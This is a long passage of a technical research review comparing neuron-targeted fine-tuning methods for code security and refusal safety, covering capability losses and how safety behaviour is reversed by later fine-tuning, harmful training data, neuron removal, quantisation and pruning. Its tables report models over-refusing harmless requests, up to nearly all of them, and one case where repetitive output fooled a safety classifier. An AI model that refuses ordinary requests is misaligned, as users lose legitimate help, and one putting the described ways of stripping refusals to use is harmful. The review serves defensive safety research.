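The dispute concerns only feed-forward hidden units, and fewer than a third of GoodVibe's neurons correspond to them. In the Llama and Qwen models, a hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers, each computed from its own row of weights. GoodVibe selects 100 of these rows in each block. It also selects 150 rows that produce the queries, keys and values used in attention, and the remaining 100 write to coordinates of the residual stream.

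The difference matters because Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in hidden units, partly because the residual stream needs more compression. If she is right, even someone who accepts Goodfire's view should doubt that GoodVibe's residual-stream neurons each have a single function. Shi and colleagues' method for refusal safety fits Goodfire's view much better, because they select hidden units and train only what those units write to the residual stream.

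If hidden units do mostly have one job, researchers could read descriptions of the selected ones and check whether the jobs have anything to do with security. Fine-tuning might also be easier to understand, because Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that it reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. They could also steer models with single neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods. (Their study of unlearning is less encouraging, as most of the methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.)

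A neuron with one clear function may still be a bad choice for training. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron might well score highly on a set of security questions, but changing its output to improve answers about password cracking would also change answers about the Bible.

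Sceptics think a small set of neurons is unlikely to contain most of what a model uses for security. In Qwen3-14B, one of GoodVibe's models, the method selects inputs to at most 4,000 hidden units, while inneratom-ai's figures imply that the model needs about 187,000 units for an average token. Writing a length check may need far fewer, and training a few neurons could still change the result if they strongly affect the others. In that case, the choice of neurons would be an engineering decision, judged by how much safer the code becomes and how much else changes, whether or not the neurons represent security.

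## Before-and-after tests of other capabilities

To check whether GoodVibe weakens a model's other abilities, Thang and colleagues ran four standard tests on each model before and after training. GSM8K contains school maths problems, ARC Challenge contains science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. On average, scores fell by 1.03%. In maths, science and general knowledge, most models' scores rose or fell slightly, with no consistent pattern. The coding results were less even. Several models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had what Thang and colleagues call "moderate decreases", while Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B stayed level or improved slightly.

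Six models and four tests give 24 results, and an average over that many can hide a large loss. If two models each lost 12 points on coding and nothing else changed, the average loss would be one point, the same as if every model had lost one point on every test. The 12-point losses would matter much more to someone using those two models to write code.

LiveCodeBench is therefore the most relevant of the four tests. It runs the programs that a model writes, so a model can't score well with code that only looks right. But its problems come from programming contests and the models answer in Python, so we can't tell from the scores whether the C++ programs that GoodVibe's judge labelled safe did what the user asked.

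Larger security gains didn't always come with coding losses. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained 46 and 61 points on C++ security and got worse at coding, but Gemma-3-4B gained 66 points and kept its coding ability. Gemma-3-12B also kept its coding ability, though its C++ security score rose by only about one point.

Small changes on a single test may be chance. Suppose training changes the model's result on 132 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{132} \approx 11.5$ questions, or 0.9 percentage points. A one-point fall on GSM8K for one model would therefore mean little, but an average fall of that size over 24 results is probably real.

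### Did the restriction protect the other abilities?

Thang and colleagues didn't report these tests for the models they trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, or for those where they chose neurons by activation instead of gradient. So we know roughly how much ability GoodVibe's models lost, but not whether they would have lost more with another method.

The training was short, with two passes over 424 programs per language. Full fine-tuning on so little data might also have lowered scores on other capabilities by about 1%, in which case restricting the update gave no protection, or it might have lowered them by 10%, which would make the restriction very valuable. The paper's argument that full fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting relies on earlier studies with other data and settings.

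### Uneven losses from refusal training

Shi and colleagues tested Targeted Neuron Tuning, their method for refusal safety, more thoroughly. They trained a separate version of each model against each of four attacks, then ran five multiple-choice tests on all 16 versions. They also counted how often the models refused 100 harmless requests. In the table, "after" gives the lowest and highest averages among a model's four versions, while the refusal figures after training are averages over the four:

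| Model | Five-test average: before | Five-test average: after | Largest fall on one test | Harmless requests refused: before | Harmless requests refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.6 | 45.2 to 45.6 | 3.7 points or less | 15% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.2 | 47.6 to 49.9 | 3.7 points | 1% | 1.75% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.0 | 57.1 to 59.5 | 2.4 points | 4% | 5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.3 | 62.6 to 64.1 | 8.2 points | 0% | 8.25% |

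The average fell in 15 of the 16 versions, by 1.3 points overall. This is close to GoodVibe's figure, although the tests, models and target behaviour differ. Shi and colleagues conclude that their method "hardly impairs" general ability. This is reasonable for the first three models but too generous for LLaMA-3-8B.

That model's average also hides changes in opposite directions. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 77.9 to between 69.7 and 72.9. Its ARC score fell from 61.3 to between 56.4 and 57.5, while its TruthfulQA score rose by 2.1 to 2.7 points. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, so training a model to be cautious might raise its score without improving its knowledge. Excluding TruthfulQA, the worst version's average fell by 3.9 points instead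 of 2.7.

For both LLaMA models, the version trained on the Chinese-language attack did worst. Before training, these models usually answered that attack in English, so this version had to learn to answer in Chinese as well as to refuse. This larger change in behaviour may explain the larger loss, but the pattern didn't hold for the other two models.

The capability loss was large for such a small update. In the larger of the two LLaMA-3-8B settings compared with LoRA, the method trains 416 hidden units, whose outgoing weights make up about 0.02% of the model. Training few weights evidently doesn't guarantee a small effect on other abilities. Here too, nobody ran the capability tests on versions trained with LoRA or with random neurons.

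### Refusing harmless requests

LLaMA-3-8B's extra refusals of harmless requests are probably a side effect of training only on refusals. Shi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "cannot" and "illegal". Two human reviewers each agreed with these automatic labels 98% of the time.

The results include one comparison at nearly equal safety, with Self Reminder, which only adds an instruction to behave responsibly. On the three English-language attacks, LLaMA-3-8B gave safe answers at least 99% of the time with either method. With Self Reminder, it refused 27% of harmless requests, about three times as many as after neuron training. This is good evidence that neuron training works better than a simple instruction for this model, but it doesn't show how neuron training compares with LoRA.

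Multiple-choice tests can miss over-refusal almost entirely, as an experiment by Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronTune*, illustrates. They used DINM, an existing method for refusal safety that edits the weights of one layer, and varied how much of the layer it could change in LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Share of the layer edited | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
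|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2% | 64.4% |
| 5% | 42.7% | 4% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 82.5% | 42% | 59.6% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 86% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 98% | 0.00% |

Between the 5% and 20% edits, the MMLU score fell by only two points, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 86%. Testing only MMLU would not have revealed that the model had become useless for most ordinary requests.

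In the table, smaller edits did less damage to other capabilities, but they also produced fewer refusals of harmful requests. To tell whether restricting updates helps, we would need to compare the damage from a small edit and a large edit that made the model equally safe.

GoodVibe's training contains no refusals, so this problem is less likely there. The closest equivalent for code security would be a model that adds needless checks or drops a feature because it looks risky. LiveCodeBench might detect this behavior when it causes a program to fail, but contest problems rarely involve the database queries and file operations where a model might become overcautious.

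### Why safety and helpfulness interfere

Shared neurons could explain why training one capability interferes with another. Chen and colleagues looked for this overlap in refusal safety by training models separately on seven sets of human or automated preferences, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. For each set, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how much training had changed their activations. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to either.

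About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If each list held 20,000 of Llama-2's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, as in the main experiments, two random lists would share only about 1,100 on average. Part of the overlap may come from the scoring method, since a neuron with large activations can show a large change whatever the training is for. But that would also raise the correlation with reasoning, so it can't easily explain why safety and helpfulness are so much closer to each other than to reasoning.

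When Chen and colleagues copied activations from the helpful version of Llama-2 into these shared neurons in the safety-trained version, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions, so safety and helpfulness conflicted in all three models. The two scores use different scales, so we can't directly compare the sizes of their changes.

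Suppose safe refusals need a shared neuron to have an activation of 2, helpful answers need it to be 0, and the penalty for missing either target is the square of the distance. If the neuron has the same activation $a$ on every prompt, the total penalty is

$$(a-2)^2 + a^2$$

The best compromise is $a = 1$, which leaves a penalty of 1 on each side. Freezing every other neuron doesn't remove this conflict, and careful selection makes it worse if the selected neurons are exactly the ones both behaviours need. But the conflict disappears if the activation can be 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on all other prompts.

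The overlap can't explain all the losses in Targeted Neuron Tuning. LLaMA-3-8B got worse at choosing plausible endings and answering science questions, neither of which has much to do with being a helpful assistant. No equivalent study exists for code security, where writing secure programs would most likely compete with the general ability to write programs.

### Adjusting two sets of neurons

NeuronTune deals with the conflict by selecting neurons for both purposes. Pan and colleagues first use integrated gradients to find feed-forward neurons that help the model give a safe answer under attack. They then find another set that helps it answer ordinary questions well. The weights stay fixed, and training only learns a number by which to multiply each selected neuron's activation. The loss includes both goals:

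$$L = \lambda L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{utility}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a change that lowers the safety loss by 0.2 but raises the utility loss by 0.3 increases the total loss, so training would avoid it. GoodVibe and Targeted Neuron Tuning have no utility loss term to prevent such a change.

The training procedure repeatedly adjusts a temporary copy of the multipliers on one sample of data, tests the copy on a different sample, and uses the result to update the original multipliers. This is a form of meta-learning, which is used to search for starting values that adapt well to new examples.

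Some neurons appear on both lists. Pan and colleagues argue that the two terms push such a neuron's multiplier towards a middle value, usually near 1, which leaves its activation almost unchanged. They found only 64 to 104 shared neurons, depending on the lengths of the lists, which held up to 2,000 neurons. Chen and colleagues, who looked for neurons that training had changed instead of neurons that influenced particular answers, found far more overlap. The overlap between safety and usefulness neurons therefore depends heavily on how researchers define each group.

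The results for refusal safety were mixed:

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before | Harmful requests refused: after | Harmless requests refused: before | Harmless requests refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 38.6% | 91.6% | 1% | 1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 49.7% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 53.1% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0% | 65.0% | 2% | 4% |

Refusals of harmless requests barely changed, but LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 64.4% to 60.9% and its text became less fluent. With NeuronTune, the model refused harmful requests 7 percentage points more often than with the 5% DINM edit, a small change to one layer. But its MMLU score was about one point lower, so scaling selected neurons wasn't clearly better.

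Scaling more safety neurons improved safety but had larger side effects on harmless requests. With 500 utility neurons, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased refusals of harmful requests from 41% to 84%, and refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 7%. The entropy of answers to harmless requests, which measures how varied the text is, fell from 6.1 to 4.3 bits, suggesting that the answers became more repetitive.

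One control experiment suggests that refusal rates alone can be misleading. Without the learned adjustment of the multipliers, the model apparently refused 94% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, but the entropy of its answers to harmful requests fell from 6.8 to 1.7 bits. The model was probably repeating itself, and the classifier counted the output as safe because it contained nothing harmful.

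### Turning the change on only when needed

Another way to avoid the conflict is to make the size of the change depend on the prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) does this for refusal safety with an ordinary LoRA update and a small added network called a gate. Before the model starts answering, the gate uses the model's activations on the prompt to calculate a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Each layer with an update then computes

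$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ holds the original weights and $\Delta W$ is the safety update. Suppose the update would add 0.5 to one neuron's activation at full strength. With $g = 0.95$ on a harmful prompt it adds 0.475, and with $g = 0.02$ on a recipe request it adds only 0.01. If $g$ were exactly zero, the model would behave exactly as it did before training.

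The gate learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Training gives extra weight to suspicious-looking harmless prompts and disguised harmful ones, because these are the easiest to confuse. The LoRA part learns only from harmful prompts with safe answers, so it can specialise in refusing while the gate keeps it from affecting ordinary requests.

Training only the security neurons in Llama-3-8B reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5%. The model scored 73.5% on GSM8K, about 7 percentage points higher than versions trained on the same data with full fine-tuning or an ungated LoRA. Gemma-2-2B scored 42% on GSM8K, compared with around 38% with the other two methods. These figures are medians of three runs.

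Full fine-tuning and LoRA had almost the same GSM8K scores in both models, although LoRA trains a tiny fraction as many parameters. So training fewer parameters doesn't seem to have protected maths ability in this experiment, while limiting the update to certain prompts did. This gives some reason to doubt that GoodVibe would preserve ability simply because it trains few parameters. But LoRA still changes many neurons slightly, so GoodVibe might do better.

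A gate can also set $g$ wrongly. If a well-disguised attack gets a low $g$, the model would respond almost as it did before the training. The model might also needlessly refuse a harmless question about poisons because the gate gave it a high $g$.

A gate would be harder to use for code security, where the risky requests are ordinary ones. A gate that detected requests for code would protect history and maths answers, but it would still apply the full update to all programming. To protect coding ability as well, the gate would have to predict which programs are likely to have a flaw.

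### Forgetting at equal gains

Comparisons of forgetting are hard to interpret when one method learns more than another, because the method that learns less may forget less simply because it changes the model less. The best evidence comparing sparse updates with methods that learn the same amount comes from research on teaching models new facts, not on code security or refusal safety.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer replaced one of the feed-forward layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each holding a trainable vector. For each token, the model combines the vectors from only the few slots that match best.

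They taught the model 1,000 facts one after another and updated only 500 slots at each step. They compared this with LoRA and full fine-tuning on an ordinary model trained on the same text. At the same level of new learning, scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell as follows:

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
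| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

These are relative drops, so a score of 20 would fall to about 2, 6 and 18. Lin and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of trainable parameters for each method. Sparse updates kept their advantage across these settings, so the advantage didn't come from choosing one convenient stopping point.

Which slots they updated mattered too. They favoured slots that the new text used often and other text used rarely, with a formula from document search called TF-IDF:

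$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{uses of the slot in this batch}}{\text{all slot uses in this batch}} \times \log\frac{\text{background batches} + 1}{\text{background batches using the slot} + 1}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. Slot A accounts for 4% of the uses in the new batch and appears in 900 background batches. Slot B accounts for 2% and appears in 10. A scores about 0.004 and B about 0.090, so the method would choose B. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by use in the new batch, the model learned about as much but forgot more. GoodVibe's ranking is similar to this simpler one because it doesn't lower the score of a neuron that also matters for everything else.

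Changing a memory slot has no effect on the answer to a prompt that doesn't use it, whereas GoodVibe's neurons use their new weights on every prompt. Targeted Neuron Tuning falls in between, since a hidden unit's new outgoing weights matter little when its activation is near zero. The good results for memory slots may therefore depend more on how rarely each slot is used than on how few slots training changes.

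Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the method on an existing model by adding memory layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on medical exam questions and measured forgetting with TriviaQA, a test of general facts, and with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better:

| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
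|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory with a trainable scale | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot much less but also learned less. When Gupta and colleagues let training adjust how strongly each memory layer affected the model, the gain rose from 2.5 to 3.4 points and the drop on TriviaQA grew from 0.4 to 3.3. So some of the method's apparent advantage in forgetting came from learning less, although perplexity still worsened far less than with LoRA. The added layers had also been trained on general conversations beforehand, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of sparse updates.

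In a similar experiment, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that sparse updates learned quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged GSM8K scores. Learning little while forgetting a lot can mean that the learning rate was badly chosen. In the sweep by Lin and colleagues, full fine-tuning at rates above 0.000005 left the model worse than the original at both the new facts and the old tasks. GoodVibe's full fine-tuning used a rate 20 times higher, though with different models and data.

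### A fair test of restricted training

Researchers would need to compare methods at the same security gain to find out whether restricting the update preserves ability. Suppose training selected neurons raises code security by 40 points and lowers coding test scores by 2, while LoRA raises security by 55 and lowers scores by 3. LoRA might have lowered scores by only 1 point if training had stopped at a security gain of 40, so we couldn't tell from these results which method is better.

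The researchers would train copies of one model in at least four ways, using gradient-selected neurons, random neurons, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They would try several learning rates for each method and save the model at many points during training. They could then plot security gain against loss of other capabilities and compare the methods' losses at the same gain of, say, 30 points. The random neurons should be drawn several times from the same weight matrices as the selected ones, and may need more training to reach the same gain.

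If training the selected neurons harms other capabilities less than training random ones at the same security gain, the gradient ranking helps protect those capabilities. If both do equal harm, but less than LoRA and full fine-tuning, the protection comes from training few neurons, and it hardly matters which. If all four curves coincide, the harm depends on how much the model's behaviour changes, and training fewer neurons does not reduce it.

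A simple fifth option should be included, which is to shrink the changes made by full fine-tuning:

$$W_s = W_{\text{base}} + s\,(W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives the original model, and $s = 1$ gives the fully trained one. Values in between may keep much of the security gain with less forgetting, and they require no further training. A neuron-selection method that couldn't beat these intermediate models would be hard to justify as a way to preserve ability.

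For code security, the gain should be measured on new prompts, using tests that run the code. The capability tests should include ordinary programming in the language used for training, where interference is most likely, as well as other languages, maths and open-ended questions. For refusal safety, the capability tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Thang and colleagues could start by running their four existing tests on the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models they have already trained, but for a fair comparison they would also need to retrain those models at lower learning rates.

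## Tests of reversal by later training, compression and relearning

People often change open models after downloading them. A company might fine-tune a model on its own code. Someone with a small graphics card might quantise it (store its weights at lower precision) or prune it (set the least useful weights to zero). Any of these changes could cause a reversal, the loss of a behaviour that earlier training produced. Thang and colleagues do not report testing GoodVibe after any of these changes, and they assume in their threat model that users receive the model unchanged after training.

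The closest experiment to such a test added a third pass through the secure programs, which lowered most models' C++ scores. Gemma-3-4B fell furthest, from 89.9% to 68.6%. This is weak evidence about reversal because the three-pass models are probably separate runs rather than two-pass models trained further, since the learning-rate schedule depends on the length of training. Still, another pass through secure programs is about the mildest later training one could design, whereas a company's own code would contain some of the flaws that GoodVibe is supposed to prevent.

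Most of the relevant experiments concern refusal safety. They can show how a model loses a trained behaviour and which defences help, but the rate of loss could be quite different for code security.

### Freezing the important weights

If later training destroys a behaviour by changing the weights behind it, freezing those weights should help. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Llama2-7B-chat. They ranked its weights by importance for refusals, apparently with their SNIP scores, and froze the top ones. Then they fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the model refused all 100 harmful test requests. Afterwards, it failed to refuse this many:

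| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the amount of later training was tiny. With 100 examples, the model almost completely stopped refusing, even though two thirds of its weights were frozen.

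Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new paths around the frozen weights, an idea they take from earlier work. Suppose the frozen weights add 3 to the logit for a refusal, and the other weights add 1 to the logit for a helpful answer. If these are the only two options, the model refuses with a probability of 0.88. Fine-tuning on helpful answers might raise the other weights' contribution from 1 to 5. The frozen weights would still add 3, but the probability of a refusal would fall to 0.12.

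The experiment doesn't establish whether the rest of the model overrode the frozen neurons or the neurons stopped working because their inputs from earlier layers changed. Recording the neurons' activations on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. If the activations stayed the same, the rest of the model must have overridden them.

A company could try to keep GoodVibe's benefits by freezing the security neurons while fine-tuning on its own code, but this looks unpromising. Those neurons hold about 0.8% of the weights in CodeLlama-7B, and freezing 9.6% of weights made no difference for refusals.

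Code security might fade more slowly than refusals, though. The first few words of an answer, such as "Sure" or "I am sorry", strongly influence the rest, so a small change in their probabilities can turn a refusal into a full harmful answer. A program's security depends on choices at many points, and a small change might make only some of them insecure. Repeating the experiment with 10, 50 and 100 ordinary programs instead of the Alpaca examples would test this.

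### Training neurons that later training may leave alone

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tried to make refusals last by choosing the neurons more carefully. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in both the attention and feed-forward parts. To score a neuron $N$ on a harmful request $x$, they switch it off and measure how far the layer's output moves:

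$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

$h(x)$ is the normal output and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the output without the neuron. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if the distance between the two outputs passes a threshold for every harmful request in the sample. Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons, chosen this way, raised Llama2-7B-Chat's average rate of harmful answers from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%.

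The basic method, SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons, with one pass through 50 refusals of harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 36% of plain harmful requests before this training and to none afterward.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the maths problems in GSM8K's training set. Nothing in those problems encourages harmful answers, but the rates of harmful answers rose sharply:

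| Model | Before any extra training | After maths training only | SN-Tune, then maths | Robust version, then maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Training on a few thousand maths problems removed nearly all of the benefit of SN-Tune for Mistral. The model went from 0% after SN-Tune to 72% after the maths training, only 7 points below the version that never had the safety training.

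The robust version, RSN-Tune, kept more of its effect after maths training. It scores neurons a second time on Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", which matter for text in general, and trains only the safety neurons that aren't among them. Zhao and colleagues reason that maths training changes the foundation neurons and overwrites any safety training that depends on them. The models learned maths about equally well with or without this protection. Mistral scored 63.2% on GSM8K with the robust version and 63.4% without any safety training, so the lower rate of harmful answers didn't come from learning less maths.

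Even so, 26% and 41% are high rates. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to having too few safety neurons left after excluding the foundation neurons. They also have no control that trains an equally small random set of safety neurons, so the benefit might come partly from training fewer neurons. Without the robust version's score before the maths training, we can't tell how much safety Mistral lost.

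If their explanation is right, GoodVibe's changes are fairly vulnerable to later training, because many of the neurons it trains are probably general-purpose. Scoring those neurons again on ordinary text would take little compute and would help find the ones most likely to change later.

The remaining neurons might be mostly in the feed-forward parts. Wei and colleagues compared the 5% of weights most important for refusals with the 5% most important for ordinary tasks, and found that the two sets overlapped less in the feed-forward parts than in the attention parts. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons were in the attention parts, which may be one reason so few survived the filter.

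### Copying damaged neurons back

Another approach is to repair the damage after it happens. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a company that fine-tunes its model for customers, some of whom upload data containing harmful instructions. After fine-tuning, the company copies selected weights from a safer model into the customer's version, with no further training.

They first make an exaggerated version of the company's safe model. They have one set of LoRA weights from imitating safe answers, $W_0$, and a safer set from preference training, $W_a$, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. The exaggerated version continues past the safer set in the same direction:

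$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0$$

If a weight is 0.10 in $W_0$ and 0.14 in $W_a$, and $\beta$ is 0.5, it becomes 0.16.

Next they find the roughly one-fifth of LoRA matrix entries that matter most for safe answers, and compare the customer's version of those entries with the exaggerated one in each layer. The layers where the entries have drifted furthest are the most likely to be repaired by replacing the customer's values with the exaggerated ones. The other entries keep their values from training on the customer's data.

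Yi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 training examples from SST-2, a task about whether film reviews are positive or negative. They replaced some of the examples with harmful ones. An automatic classifier judged how many of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe:

| Share of harmful training examples | Unsafe answers without repair | Unsafe answers with repair |
|---|---|---|
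| 1% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 73.8% | 27.3% |

On average, the repair reduced unsafe answers from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 95%. SafeLoRA, an earlier repair method that works on whole layers, reduced unsafe answers only to 53.1%. When the fine-tuning data was GSM8K with 5% harmful examples, the repair reduced unsafe answers from 53.2% to 15.4%.

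This worked even though freezing had failed. One difference is that freezing only keeps a safety weight at its original strength, which the rest of the model can learn to outweigh, while Yi and colleagues put in a stronger value than the original. The comparison is loose because the settings also differ in other ways. For example, their fine-tuning changed only LoRA matrices.

The method did badly when the original safety training consisted only of imitating safe answers. Unsafe answers fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%, compared with 17.0% to 31.9% for models that had preference training. Yi and colleagues think imitation leaves weaker safety behaviour in the neurons. Their formula may also contribute, because it normally uses the imitation-trained model as the weaker of its two models, and a model with no preference training lacks the usual stronger one.

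GoodVibe also trains by imitation, which is a reason for caution. But a GoodVibe model would be simple to repair, because Thang and colleagues know exactly which rows they changed. A company could save those rows, fine-tune the model on its own code, then copy them back. This would erase the later training's changes to those rows, and the restored neurons would receive somewhat different inputs from before. Adding more than the original update, much as Yi and colleagues do, might compensate for the different inputs.

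### Spreading a behaviour over more neurons

A safety behaviour concentrated in a few neurons can be fragile, because damage to those neurons may be enough to remove it. Several methods from 2026 therefore try to spread refusal behaviour across more of the model.

According to *Mask2Shield* (2026), SafeNeuron finds the neurons already involved in refusals, freezes them and trains the remaining weights to refuse as well. Wei and colleagues froze weights to protect them from later training, whereas SafeNeuron freezes neurons during safety training so that other neurons have to learn to refuse.

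Freezing may provide only weak pressure to learn, however. Suppose a model refuses with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4a_1 + w a_2)}}$$

where $a_1$ is a known safety neuron, $a_2$ is a possible backup and both activations are 1 on a harmful request. At the start, $w$ is zero. The model already refuses with a probability of 0.98, so the gradient of $-\log p$ for $w$ has a size of only 0.018. Freezing the weight of 4 doesn't change that. But if we switch $a_1$ off during training, $p$ drops to 0.5 and the gradient rises to 0.5, about 28 times as large. The backup neuron now has a strong reason to learn.

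*Mask2Shield* uses this second approach. It switches off the selected feed-forward neurons whenever the model trains on a harmful prompt. (SafeNeuron could get a similar effect without switching anything off if its loss kept rewarding a wider gap between safe and unsafe answers, even after the model had learned to refuse.)

Mask2Shield trained ten model configurations on about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. It then searched the trained models again for safety neurons and removed those, which is a harder test than removing the neurons switched off during training. After the removal, between 1 and 44 of 313 harmful prompts succeeded on the trained models, compared with between 80 and 279 on the original models.

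*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) takes a similar approach, using gradients to choose neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, keeping the sign, then switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusals, along with some random ones. It also reports much better resistance to neuron removal, with general abilities intact.

Researchers disagree about how often to search for safety neurons during training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search at intervals because a list made at the start "quickly becomes stale" as the weights change. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the safety neurons and gradually removes them while the rest of the model learns to refuse, and reports that the original list was enough.

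The two may be compatible, because *Addition by Subtraction* searches more thoroughly. It finds the top 1% of neurons, removes them, looks for the next 1% in what remains, and does this five times. A neuron that matters only when another is missing would not show up in a single search but could appear in a later round.

These results all come from removing neurons. Fine-tuning differs because it can weaken the original neurons and their backups at the same time. A model could easily pass the removal tests and still stop refusing after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

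GoodVibe could use the idea by switching off a random half of its security neurons at each training step, so that no small group becomes essential. But spreading secure coding over many more neurons as backups would conflict with its design, because Thang and colleagues want to change as little of the model as possible.

### What rounding does to a small edit

Quantisation could in principle erase GoodVibe's weight changes, because they are small. Two passes over 424 programs in batches of eight would take 106 updates. At GoodVibe's learning rate, AdamW could move a weight by roughly 0.005 at most in that many updates, and most weights would move less.

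A simple form of 4-bit quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group lie between −0.06 and 0.06, the values are 0.008 apart and include 0.020 and 0.028. If training raises a weight from 0.021 to 0.023, both round to 0.020 and the change disappears. But if training raises a weight from 0.023 to 0.025, the rounded value jumps from 0.020 to 0.028, so a change of 0.002 becomes one of 0.008.

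Over many weights, these effects tend to balance. If the original weights fall at random positions between the permitted values, a change of size $\delta$ moves a share $\delta/s$ of them to the next value, where $s$ is the spacing. The average change after rounding is

$$\frac{\delta}{s} \times s = \delta$$

So a quarter of the weights would move by 0.008 and the rest wouldn't move at all, but the average is still 0.002.

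Rounding does add noise. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs of size 1, the noise in its change in activation has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4096 \times \delta\,(s-\delta)} \approx 0.22$$

If the update matched the inputs perfectly, the intended change would be 8.2. If only 60% of the terms had the helpful sign, the change would still be about 1.6, much larger than the noise. With 8-bit quantisation, the spacing would be about 0.0005, and the noise would hardly matter.

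This suggests that rounding wouldn't wipe out a restricted update. But quantisation normally rounds every other weight in the model too, so the security neurons would get slightly different inputs, and later layers would respond slightly differently to their outputs. Where the trained model gives a safe library call only a slightly higher probability than an unsafe one, those small errors could reverse the choice. We might therefore expect most of the improvement to survive, with losses concentrated in these close cases.

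This would be easy to test because Thang and colleagues have released their code. Someone could quantise the original and trained versions of all six models to 8 and 4 bits and run the same requests through each. Rounding could make the original models' code less secure too, so the test needs both versions to show whether the gap between them shrinks.

### Pruning with the wrong sample text

Pruning poses a more specific risk. Wanda, one of the two scores that Wei and colleagues used, estimates the importance of a weight from its size and the size of its input over some sample text:

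$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}| \times \lVert x_j \rVert$$

A weight of 0.04 whose input is 0.5 on each of 10,000 tokens scores 2. Another weight of 0.04 might have an input that is active only when code copies text into a buffer. If the sample contains no such code, this weight scores zero and pruning removes it first, however much it matters for security.

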